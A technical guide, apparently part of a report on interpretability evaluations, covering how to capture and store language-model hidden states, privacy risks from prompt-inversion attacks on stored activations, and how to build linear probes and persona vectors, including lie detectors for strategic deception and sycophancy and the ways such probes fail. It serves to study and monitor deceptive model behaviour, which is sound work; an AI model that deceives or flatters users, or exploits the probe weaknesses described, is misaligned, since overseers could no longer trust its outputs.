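The notes in IBM's *vLLM.hook* repository compare an earlier version of the plug-in with vLLM's own system. When capturing only the last token, the plug-in had a lower delay, which didn't grow with the length of the prompt. When capturing all tokens, the two systems gave numerically equivalent vectors, and the plug-in didn't need the memory that the draft model takes up. IBM was testing its own product, but an evaluator can easily repeat the comparison.

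A third tool, DMI, records more kinds of values. DMI's paper, *Beyond Hidden States*, reports that vLLM's feature extracts 37 sets of hidden states from Qwen3-4B, while DMI makes roughly 438 captures per pass, including the inputs and outputs of each layer's parts. A probe on the residual stream does not use these extra values.

### Errors and how to recognise them

**Layer numbers.** Tools and papers count layers differently. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) numbers the embedding as layer 0, so its layer 20 is h(20). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), layer 0 is the output of the first layer, so layer 20 is h(21). vLLM's ids appear to count completed layers. The id for the last layer equals the number of layers, and DMI's count of 37 for the 36-layer Qwen3-4B fits ids from 0 to 36. For Qwen3-8B this gives:

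| Vector | Entry in Transformers' list | Place for a hook | vLLM's layer id |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(0), the embedding | 0 | embedding table | 0 |
| h(20) | 20 | `layers[19]` | 20 |
| h(36), before normalisation | absent | `layers[35]` | 36 |
| g, after normalisation | 36 | final normalisation | absent |

An error of one layer is hard to spot from a probe's results, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and the probe may score only slightly worse. Comparing a layer's output with the hidden states the model returns for the same text can reveal the error. The output of `layers[19]` should equal entry 20 of the returned states and differ clearly from entries 19 and 21.

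**Normalisation.** The last row of the table is based on Tsatsos's reading of the Transformers 5.19.0 code for the Qwen2 and Llama designs. In that code, every entry after the embedding is a raw residual-stream vector except the last, which has already passed through the final normalisation. Qwen3 should behave the same way. vLLM returns the last state without normalisation, so a probe trained on entry 36 from Transformers gives meaningless readings on vLLM's layer 36. The mistake shows up as a jump in vector length at the normalised state, whereas lengths usually change gradually from layer to layer. Modular's engine avoids the ambiguity by offering raw and normalised states as separate options.

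**Padding.** Software that processes several prompts together fills out the shorter ones with meaningless *padding* tokens. If the padding comes after the text, the last token of every prompt except the longest is padding. A probe may still seem to work on that token because its vector depends on the prompt. This error shows up as a reading that changes considerably when the same prompt runs alone or alongside a longer one. Tsatsos and Khatri both put the padding before the text, so the last token is a real one. Averages over a prompt also have to exclude padding, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this by using only valid token positions.

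**Template.** The quickest way to check the template is to turn the token ids back into text, with all markers visible, and read it. Common faults are a missing marker for the model's turn and a doubled start-of-text token, which appears when the template and the tokenizer each add one. A model that receives a question without a template may continue the question instead of answering it. Plain text can still be a deliberate choice. Tsatsos left the template out so that a base model and the conversational model trained from it would receive identical tokens. With or without a template, the probe's training texts and the new texts should have the same format.

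Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states produced by Transformers and vLLM can cause a whole class of bugs. In vLLM's code for Llama and Qwen models, each layer returns two vectors, the latest feed-forward update and the residual stream before that update is added. A custom hook has to add the two to get the state that Transformers reports.

To compare two engines, the evaluator sends the same token ids to both and divides the distance between the two resulting vectors by the length of one of them. For Qwen3-8B in bfloat16, Khatri found that changing only the number of prompts processed together typically changed the vectors by about 1%, so a gap of that size is probably due to rounding. *DECK* (2026) compared last-layer states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 4-bit and 16-bit weights on identical tokens and found a mean cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between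 two vectors) of 0.98. For vectors of equal length, that means a difference of about 20%. A gap that large between engines suggests that they have loaded different weights.

The first layer where the vectors differ helps locate the cause. If h(0) differs, the token ids or the embedding table don't match. If the vectors agree up to h(35) and differ at the last layer, the likely cause is normalisation.

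### Models where "the state at layer 20" is less simple

In Qwen3-8B, every layer has the same structure and adds its update to a single stream. Several newer designs depart from this.

*Hybrid-attention* models use more than one kind of attention. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, most layers use Gated DeltaNet. Ordinary attention stores separate data for every earlier token, while a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps one table of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. The residual stream still has one vector per token after each layer, and a hook captures it in the usual way. Neither the hook nor the list of hidden states includes the table, which holds what the layer has retained about the earlier text.

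Hybrid models also complicate the software, because the engine has to manage two kinds of memory. vLLM's extraction feature has supported hybrid-attention models only since version 0.22.0. Gated DeltaNet usually processes a prompt in blocks but processes generated text one token at a time. The two calculations are mathematically equal but round differently, so vectors from a replayed transcript can differ from the originals. An evaluator who replays transcripts should first measure this difference on a few examples.

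DeepSeek V4 has several parallel residual streams, in a design called *manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, or mHC. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams, writes its update back to all of them in different proportions, and mixes the streams with one another, so the formula h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l) no longer applies. With four streams of 4,096 numbers each, for instance, a token would have 16,384 numbers after each layer.

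An evaluator could save all the streams, their average, or the mixture that the next layer reads. These are different vectors, so a probe trained on one won't work on another. Saving all the streams is the cautious choice, since the evaluator can calculate the average later but can't recover the streams from it. Anyone using a ready-made tool needs to find out which of these it returns. An extra dimension or an unexpected width in the saved array suggests separate streams.

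*Looped* models, such as ByteDance's Ouro models, run the same layers several times. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies one that goes through its stack four times, so "layer 24" refers to four different states of each token. A hook on one layer runs four times per forward pass, and code that keeps only the first or last result silently discards the others. The paper uses the states from all four loops and identifies each by layer and loop.

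### Checking the vectors against the logits

The model calculates its logits from the final hidden state, so an evaluator can repeat that last calculation with the saved vectors and compare the results:

```
g = model.model.norm(h36)      # leave out if already normalised
z = model.lm_head(g)           # multiply by the unembedding
print(largest_difference(z, out.logits))
```

For Qwen3-8B, `h36` is the output of `layers[35]` or of vLLM's layer 36. Entry 36 from Transformers is already normalised, so the evaluator skips the first line, which applies the final normalisation. If the recomputed logits match the model's only when that line is left out, the saved state was already normalised. If they match the model's logits for the neighbouring token, the positions are off by one. If they don't match at any position, the weights, the token ids or the layer is wrong.

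The match doesn't have to be exact, because rounding can easily make two computed values of a logit near 20 differ by 0.125, the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. Some models also change the logits after the unembedding. Gemma 2, for example, squeezes them into the range from −30 to 30, and the evaluator has to apply the same step. If an engine reports only log probabilities, the evaluator can compare the differences between pairs of tokens, which are the same as for the logits.

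This check covers only the end of the network. Applying the same two lines to h(20) doesn't test whether that vector is right, because 16 more layers would normally change it first. Researchers do use this calculation, known as the *logit lens*, to see which words an intermediate vector resembles. When Tsatsos applied it to the direction separating unsafe from safe requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave readable words such as "anonymous". Llama-3.1-8B gave only word fragments, although nothing was wrong with its vectors.

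An intermediate layer needs a different test, which relies on the property of hooks that was a hazard during capture. The evaluator runs the model on the same ids again, with a hook on `layers[19]` that returns the saved vectors:

```
def replace(layer, inputs, output):
    return saved_h20

handle = model.model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(replace)
test = model(ids)
handle.remove()
print(largest_difference(test.logits, out.logits))
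```

The later layers now get their input entirely from the saved file. If the file contains h(20) for every token, the logits match the original ones, apart from rounding. If it contains h(21), the model applies the twenty-first layer a second time and the logits change. The test also works on vectors from vLLM, provided the evaluator loads the same checkpoint in Transformers.

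## What stored hidden states cost

The disk space that hidden states take up is the product of four numbers:

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Width is the number of entries in each vector. Schmitt-Ulms gives an example for Qwen3-8B with a sequence of "8k" tokens, four layers and 16-bit numbers. If 8k means 8,192, the formula gives 8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 entries × 2 bytes, or about 268 million bytes, which matches the 268 MB in the post. The token ids for the same sequence would fit in 33 kilobytes.

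Hidden states from a whole evaluation take up much more space. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each hidden state takes 16,384 bytes at 16 bits per value.

| What the evaluator keeps | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of every token | 328 GB | 26 TB |
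| One average vector per transcript | 164 MB | 13 GB |
| One probe score per token | 80 MB | 6.4 GB |
| One reference vector | 16 KB | 1.3 MB |

Each score takes four bytes. The token ids of all the transcripts also come to 80 MB at four bytes each, regardless of how many layers the evaluator studies.

Saving every layer can also slow down the run. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over these transcripts takes about 2.8 × 10^18 operations. If two data-centre cards together manage 5 × 10^14 operations per second, the pass takes about an hour and a half. To keep up, the disk must write 59 MB per second to save one layer, which is easy, or 4.7 GB per second to save all 80, which many drives can't sustain.

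The vectors also take up graphics card memory before they reach the disk. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the hidden states of all 80 layers take up 1.3 MB per token, four times the size of the data that attention keeps for earlier tokens (about 328 KB per token).

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

The largest stores of hidden states come from projects that train *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will match a recognisable concept. Training them takes billions of hidden states, far more than fitting a simple probe does.

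For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, most of them on 4 or 8 billion tokens. They stored activations as 32-bit numbers. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB (a TiB is about 1.1 TB) for one layer and one site, which is a place within the layer, such as the residual stream. With a width of 3,584, the formula gives a similar figure of 115 TB, or 104 TiB. The activations for all sites and layers of the two smaller models took about 17 PiB, or 19,000 TB.

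They stored all this so that they could train many autoencoders on the same data and retrain them at will. By their calculation, keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They say regenerating would make more sense if there were too little disk space, the disks were too slow, or the exact training settings were known in advance. Disk speed was a serious constraint because training a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model required more than 1 GiB per second. They built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same disk reads.

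He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, generated activations from Llama-3.1-8B during training instead of saving them first. They filled a temporary buffer with activations, shuffled it, trained on half of it, and ran the model again to refill it. This let them train an autoencoder on a single data-centre card. They estimate that saving the activations first would have needed about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 MB per second. The drawback was that training autoencoders of two sizes at the same place in the model meant generating the same activations again.

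Both projects date from 2024, and a later one stored more data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement gives a total of about 110 petabytes for a set of tools covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This is about five times the first release's total of about 20 PiB, which includes the largest model and some longer training runs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in the accompanying technical paper that they largely kept the earlier training method but also trained tools that combine several layers.

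Storing the hidden states from all 80 layers for an evaluator's 20 million tokens takes 26 TB, about one four-thousandth of what Gemma Scope 2 took.

### Storing fewer bits

The easiest way to save space is to store hidden states at no higher precision than the model used to compute them. If the model runs in bfloat16, saving its states as 32-bit numbers doubles the file size and adds no information. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) notes that SAELens, a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders, saves 32-bit numbers by default.

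General-purpose file compression saves little after that. Yeung found that zstd, a common lossless method, shrank GPT-2's 16-bit activations from 1,536 to 1,419 bytes per token, about 8%. Larger savings require *quantization*, the same kind of rounding used to shrink a model's weights.

CLT-Forge (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but model computation across several layers. To save space, the researchers rounded activations to 8 bits, with one scaling factor per layer, and then compressed them with zstd. This reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

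They also report that the store for a 300-million-token training run on Llama-3.2-1B shrank from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. That would be a five-fold saving, which doesn't match the 3.6-fold figure. The 20 TB fits the formula for one 16-bit vector per layer (300 million × 16 layers × 2,048 × 2 bytes is 19.7 TB), and a 3.6-fold saving would leave about 5.5 TB. The smaller saving is the safer one to use when planning disk space.

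An error of 12.5% is high for 8-bit numbers, and the single scaling factor per layer may be the reason. A few entries of a hidden state are often far larger than the rest, and the scaling factor has to be large enough to cover them. Suppose one entry is 140, the others are around 1, and the evaluator rounds to 4 bits, with levels from −7 to 7. Each step is then 20 wide, so every entry between −10 and 10 rounds to zero, including all those around 1.

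As a remedy, Yeung tested standardising each entry position before rounding. The software subtracts that position's average over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation, so all positions have a similar range. It stores the averages and standard deviations only once, so the file stays almost the same size. On GPT-2, standardising cut the relative error of 4-bit storage from 46% to 10%.

Evaluators need to know how rounding affects a probe. Yeung trained linear probes for film-review sentiment and news topics on original and compressed activations, and compared the probes' accuracy and directions. The 4-bit version in this test also applied a fixed random rotation after standardising. That step made no detectable difference in Yeung's autoencoder tests.

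| Storage | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (sentiment / topics) | Cosine similarity to the original direction (sentiment / topics) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, standardised and rotated | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 4 bits, standardised and rotated | +0.1 / 0.0 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| 4 bits, plain | −6.1 / −5.5 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| 256 principal components | −0.5 / −1.6 | 0.50 / 0.55 |

For comparison, the directions of probes trained on different samples of the same uncompressed data had a similarity of about 0.8. Standardised 4-bit storage therefore changed the probe less than using different training examples did.

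The last row covers a different kind of compression, which keeps only the 256 directions along which the activations vary most. On sentiment, the probe lost half a percentage point of accuracy, but its direction was very different from the original. Checking only accuracy would miss this change, which matters to anyone who wants to save the direction and reuse it.

Yeung also computed the difference between the average activations of two classes, a common way to build a reference vector. With standardised and rotated 4-bit storage, this vector had a similarity of at least 0.9999 to the original. Rounding errors partly cancel in an average, which probably explains why these vectors were less affected than trained probes. Plain 4-bit storage still lowered the similarity to 0.88 on sentiment and 0.79 on topics.

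Sparse autoencoders are much more sensitive. When Yeung retrained one on GPT-2 activations rounded from 32 to 16 bits, only about 60% of its features reappeared. Changing only the random seed preserved even fewer, 23%, so most of the apparent compression damage comes from unstable training. Standardised 4-bit storage preserved 38% of the features, and plain 4-bit storage preserved 16%.

In the example evaluation, 4-bit storage would shrink one layer's states from 328 GB to 82 GB. But Yeung tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, and plain 4-bit storage did worse on Pythia, the larger model. Before compressing a 70-billion-parameter model's states, an evaluator should train the probe on the original and compressed versions of a small sample and compare the probes' directions as well as their accuracy. If the evaluator needs only one layer, buying a larger disk may be simpler.

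### Storing fewer tokens

Another way to save space is to store fewer hidden states and reuse them. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total amount of autoencoder training and varied the number of distinct activations. Autoencoder quality rose quickly as the store grew, then levelled off. Beyond that point, reusing stored activations worked almost as well as generating new ones.

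The largest runs on Llama-3.1-8B used 1.28 billion activations for training. For a dictionary of about 16,000 directions, a store of 20 million was enough to come within 0.005 of the best *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. At 16 bits, this cuts one layer's file from 10.5 TB to 164 GB, a factor of 64. A dictionary eight times larger needed 160 million activations, which cuts the file by a factor of eight. The store size needed also depended on the text. With half as much training and a dictionary of 32,000 directions, mathematical text needed 80 million activations and Python code needed 40 million.

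Replaying stored hidden states can't supply a feature that was never stored. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature occurs with probability p in each independent sample, a store of U samples misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. The same formula applies to rare behaviour in an evaluation. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a lie, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing none. An evaluator who can't store everything should therefore keep all the known examples of the behaviour and sample only from the rest.

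### What to keep

A file with every token's hidden state at one layer lets the evaluator train new probes later, choose different token positions and find which sentence produced a high reading. It doesn't help with layers the evaluator didn't save. An evaluator who hasn't chosen a layer can save all 80 for a few hundred transcripts, compare them, and save only the best one for the rest. Saving all 80 layers for 300 transcripts takes 786 GB.

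**Averages.** For a linear probe, an average vector preserves more than it may seem to. If d is the probe's direction and h1 to hn are the hidden states of a transcript, then

d · average(h1, …, hn) = average(d · h1, …, d · hn)

The evaluator can therefore calculate the average reading for any direction, including one discovered years later, but can't recover the highest reading in the transcript or its position. If a lie takes up 20 of 2,000 tokens and raises the reading by 5 on each, the average rises by only 0.05. The evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping separate averages for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Storing all three at all 80 layers takes 39 GB for the example evaluation.

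The running total for an average should be a 32-bit number, even if the average is saved in 16 bits. Bfloat16 keeps only about eight binary digits of precision, so a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back down. The average of 2,000 ones would then come out as 0.128 instead of 1.

An evaluator who keeps only the probe's scores can check a threshold or recalculate an error rate, but can't try another probe. The scores also can't be corrected if the evaluator later finds that the probe responded to the length of the answers or that the hook was on the wrong layer.

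The last option is to store only the token ids and the details needed to repeat the run, such as the checkpoint and the number format. This keeps every layer and position available but requires another pass through the model. Rounding will make the new vectors differ slightly from the old ones, so a score very close to a threshold could cross it.

Whether another pass is cheaper than storage depends on local prices. At illustrative prices of $3 an hour for a rented card and $0.02 per gigabyte per month for storage, one more pass in the example evaluation would cost about $9. Storage would cost about $7 a month for one layer and $524 a month for all 80. At these prices, storage is cheaper only for one layer over a short period, although Lieberum and colleagues expected it to be cheaper in general.

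Draye and colleagues found that reading saved activations was faster than recomputing them, but that writing them took extra time at the start. Storing them therefore saves time only after a certain number of uses, and that number is lower if several machines write in parallel. An evaluator who trains dozens of probes on the same layer should keep that layer's states until the work is finished.

Recomputing also requires continued access to the same model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights, but a hosted model may change or disappear. An evaluator who gets 20 business days with a closed model can't return a year later to read another layer, so they must decide during those days which states to save, if the terms allow saving any.

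For most evaluations of an open-weight model, a reasonable compromise is to keep the text, the recipe and the averages at every layer permanently, and to keep every token's state at one or two layers until the analysis is finished.

### Stored states can reveal the text

A folder of hidden states can contain the transcripts in recoverable form, and recovering them doesn't always take an attack. The files that vLLM writes contain the token ids next to the vectors, and anyone with the model's public tokenizer can turn those ids back into text. vLLM's instructions use an example folder under `/tmp`, which other users of a shared machine may be able to read.

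Deleting the token ids doesn't protect the text. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method tries candidate tokens one position at a time, using the vectors for all positions at a single layer, and a file with every token's hidden state contains those vectors. They say an attacker might also get them from leaked attention caches, shared computing services or interfaces that return hidden states.

Their recovery experiments don't establish how well attacks work on long, realistic prompts or on vectors from deep in the model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) addresses both and reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, longer than the transcripts in the example evaluation. Its test prompts included medical dialogues and requests for help with code. Some of the attacks worked without access to the model's weights. The paper also tested adding random noise to the vectors as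 a defence, but the attack recovered text with a similar meaning even when the noise significantly damaged the model's later output.

Rounding to 4 bits probably offers little protection either. A vector of 8,192 four-bit numbers still has 32,768 bits, and an attacker who already knows the preceding text needs only 17 bits to identify the next token among about 128,000 possibilities.

Averages and single vectors are harder to invert. The last token's final state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector alone. An attacker who already suspects a particular text can confirm the guess by running the model on that text and comparing the result with the stored vector. This also works for an average if the attacker knows which tokens went into it.

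Stored hidden states therefore need the same protection as the transcripts, including the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates. If an evaluator deletes a conversation because the user withdrew consent, the evaluator must also delete its vectors, so each vector needs a label linking it to its transcript. Confidential test questions need the same caution, since publishing their hidden states could reveal the questions to a developer. A probe's direction, computed from thousands of transcripts, is usually safer to share than the states used to train it.

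## Building a reference vector and choosing the layer

To turn recorded hidden states into a measurement, an evaluator needs something to compare them with. A *reference vector* is a saved direction or average that serves this purpose. The usual recipe for building one has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as whether the instructions ask for honesty or deception.
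2. Run the model on them and record hidden states at a fixed token position.
3. Calculate a direction that separates the two groups.
4. Run the model on ordinary texts and set a threshold that very few of them exceed.
5. Measure the error rates on texts unlike those in the earlier steps.

### Contrast pairs

Two texts that differ only in the property of interest form a *contrast pair*. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained lie detectors on 306 such pairs. In one pair, the user asks for accurate information in one text and false information in the other, but both texts contain the same reply, which names the blue whale as the world's largest mammal. They trained the detectors only on hidden states from the replies.

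Since the replies are identical, a probe can't separate them by their words. Their hidden states differ only because attention carries information from the instruction into them. Subtracting one reply's hidden states from the other's cancels much of what they share, such as the topic and the grammar. But neither reply is a lie, so the difference reflects an instruction to deceive. The evaluator has to test separately whether the same direction appears when a model lies without being told to.

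Some properties can't change unless the wording changes too. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, including *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Their sycophancy pairs combine one user message with two different replies, so a probe could learn to detect agreement of any kind. To discourage this, they included replies that agree with a user who is right, which make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. They did not separately check how the probes scored those replies.

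The evaluator also has to exclude tokens that reveal the label. A probe trained on the instruction could just detect the word "deceptive". Chat-template markers don't reveal the label, but they dilute an average. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes situations, these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example before the researchers removed them.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the technical settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B that varied the instructions, the facts, the reply tokens and the layer. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% of the variation in performance, the layer 5.8%, the set of facts 4.5% and the tokens 0.3%. The Gemma experiment compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the layer's small share doesn't mean that any layer will work.

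### Difference of means and persona vectors

The simplest direction is the *difference of means*:

d = average(h with the property) − average(h without it)

This requires no training and has no settings to tune. As with any single-direction probe, the reading is d · h.

A *persona vector* (Chen et al., 2025) is a difference of means for a character trait. The evaluator writes system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to show the trait and others telling it to show the opposite, then asks it the same questions under both. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of AI answers and grading in education, used five versions of each instruction and 20 questions.

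Models don't always follow instructions to show or avoid a trait, so another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for that trait. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), answers under the positive prompt were kept only if they scored above 50, and answers under the negative prompt only if they scored below 50. The evaluator averages the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining answer, averages the results for each prompt, and subtracts the negative average from the positive one.

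*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies this to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, with a stricter filter that keeps a question only if both of its answers pass. The persona vector is then

v = (1/n) × sum of (Pi − Ni)

where Pi and Ni are the average hidden states of the altruistic and non-altruistic answers to question i, and n is the number of questions that remain. If the evaluator filtered each answer on its own, the two groups could end up with different questions, and v would partly reflect the topics.

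A useful check is to shuffle the labels and calculate the vector again. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does this for vectors that change a model's behaviour. Adding the real sycophancy vector to the model's hidden states raised its sycophancy rating by 42.5 points, while shuffled and random vectors of the same size lowered the rating in eight of ten cases. For a detector, shuffled vectors should give an AUROC near 0.5 on average.

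### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

Another way to use a reference vector is to save the average hidden state of each class and check which one a new hidden state more closely resembles. Cosine similarity works poorly for this comparison when one entry is much larger than the rest, as often happens in hidden states.

Take two classes with averages (100, 2, 1) and (100, 4, 2). Their cosine similarity is

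(100 × 100 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (√10,005 × √10,020) = 0.9998

By this measure the classes look almost identical, because the 100 dominates both vectors. Their difference is d = (0, 2, 1), so the first entry of a hidden state h doesn't affect the reading d · h. The reading is 5 for the first average and 10 for the second. A new hidden state of (103, 3.8, 2.1) has a reading of 9.7, so it clearly belongs to the second class. Its cosine similarities to the two averages are 0.99980 and 0.99999, which both round to 1 in bfloat16.

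*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports the same problem with 948 social situations, each presented to a model under several personas. Hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 whether they came from different personas in the same situation or from the same persona in different situations. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the hidden state that a neutral persona produced in the same situation. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the average over all personas instead.

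In the small example, subtracting the overall average of (100, 3, 1.5) leaves (0, −1, −0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), which have a cosine similarity of −1. This is no better a measure of separation, because subtracting the midpoint of two equally weighted class averages always leaves exact opposites. Separation depends on how far apart the class averages are along d compared with how widely individual texts scatter around them.

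### Logistic regression

Large entries can also make a difference of means unreliable if they vary from text to text. Suppose the first entry in the example has a standard deviation of 10 and the other two have 0.5. With 50 independent texts per class, the estimated difference in the first entry will typically be off by about 2, so the evaluator might get d = (2, 2, 1) instead of (0, 2, 1). The class averages are still 5 apart along this direction, but readings within each class now have a standard deviation of about 20. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC falls from over 0.999 to about 0.57.

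Contrast pairs reduce this error when both texts in a pair have similar first entries. Another remedy is to divide each entry of d by its variance, which gives (0.02, 8, 4) and brings the AUROC back above 0.999. The general version also accounts for entries that vary together:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ limits the correction, since Σ is hard to estimate from a few hundred texts. With a very large λ, w points in the same direction as d.

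*Logistic regression* reaches a similar kind of direction through training. It turns a hidden state x into a probability that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts w and the constant b to minimise

sum of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (λ/2) × |w|²

Before training, the evaluator usually standardises each entry over the training data. The averages and standard deviations belong in the saved file with w and b, since w gives wrong readings without them. Software differs in how it expresses the penalty λ. The scikit-learn library takes C = 1/λ, so λ = 10 becomes C = 0.1.

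The penalty matters because hidden states have so many entries. With 306 pairs and about six tokens per reply (the median in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data), an evaluator has roughly 3,700 vectors, fewer than the 8,192 entries in each of Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states. When there are fewer vectors than entries, some direction almost always separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe works.

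Directions that account for covariance usually detect better than a difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models. The best version of w reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Bajwa and Poesio found a smaller advantage for logistic regression on unseen high-stakes conversations (0.774 against 0.737, averaging over tokens), but their best sycophancy detector was a difference of means. Both methods take little compute once the hidden states are available, so an evaluator can calculate both directions and compare them on validation data.

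### A lie detector, step by step

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described a widely used lie detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B to check their own code. In outline, the procedure is:

```
x      = hidden states after layer 22, reply tokens only
m, s   = average(x), standard_deviation(x)
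w, b   = logistic_regression((x - m) / s, labels, penalty = 10)

score(text) = average over reply tokens of  w · ((h - m) / s) + b
threshold   = 99th percentile of score(1,000 ordinary texts)
```

The training texts are true statements placed after honest or deceptive instructions, as in the blue whale example. The original method omits the last five tokens of each statement. The ordinary texts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers. The test instead uses 371 scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive answer.

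The reproduction reached an AUROC of 0.963. At the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary texts, the probe flagged 86.7% of deceptive answers (its *recall*).

With 1,000 ordinary texts, about ten lie above the threshold, so chance considerably affects where it falls. The actual false positive rate on similar texts could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. Using 10,000 texts, as Casademunt and colleagues did for their later probes, narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

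The threshold must also be set on the same kind of score that the test uses. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for setting the threshold. They had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, and the correction reduced this to 73.2%. If the probe scores whole texts, the evaluator must take the 99th percentile of whole-text scores. Pooling the scores of all tokens gives a different threshold, because long texts then count for more than short ones. Such an error does not change the AUROC, which is computed without a fixed threshold.

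A low false positive rate on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a low rate on honest answers in unusual situations. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. On the role-play test, it had a recall of 0.901 at the 1% threshold but an AUROC of only 0.817. The AUROC is at least the recall multiplied by the share of honest answers that stay below the threshold, so at least 9% of the honest role-play answers must have exceeded it (1 − 0.817/0.901). An evaluator should therefore also measure false positives on honest texts that resemble the suspicious ones.

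Good results on one model and test may not carry over to others. On Qwen3-32B, the procedure gave an AUROC of 0.791 on role-play, 0.606 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 0.553 on politically censored topics. These figures are probably too high, because Casademunt and colleagues used the same three datasets to choose among ten instruction pairs and all the model's layers.

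Bajwa and Poesio used similar training pairs on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of their five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs of the same kind, but none exceeded 0.706 on the role-play test. They suspect this fell short of the 70-billion-parameter result because their model is smaller.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the original type of probe to Llama 3.3 70B in the role of characters such as a conspiracy theorist. The AUROC was 0.862 when truthful answers followed a normal assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, it fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. A test in which the prompt predicts the label can therefore make a probe look much better at detecting falsehoods than it is. Such shortcuts in the text are a general problem for probes.

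### Choosing the layer

The standard method is to train a probe at every layer and compare the results. This requires three sets of texts: training data to fit the probes, validation data to choose the layer, and test data to evaluate the chosen probe. Both members of a contrast pair must be in the same set, or the test will include statements that closely resemble the training data.

Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, because the best layer's score is partly due to luck. Suppose 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator measures each on 200 texts. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 84.6% on average. Errors at different layers of one model are strongly related, so the real effect is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best test accuracy among 12 layers with the accuracy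 at a layer chosen on separate data, and found differences of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Searching over instructions and token positions as well can inflate the result further.

Separate validation data isn't enough if it has the same flaws as the training data. When von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for the original lie detector using held-out pairs of the training type, they got layer 4 of Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe could probably already detect the instruction. When they used deceptive role-play data instead, they got layer 22, the same layer as in the original work.

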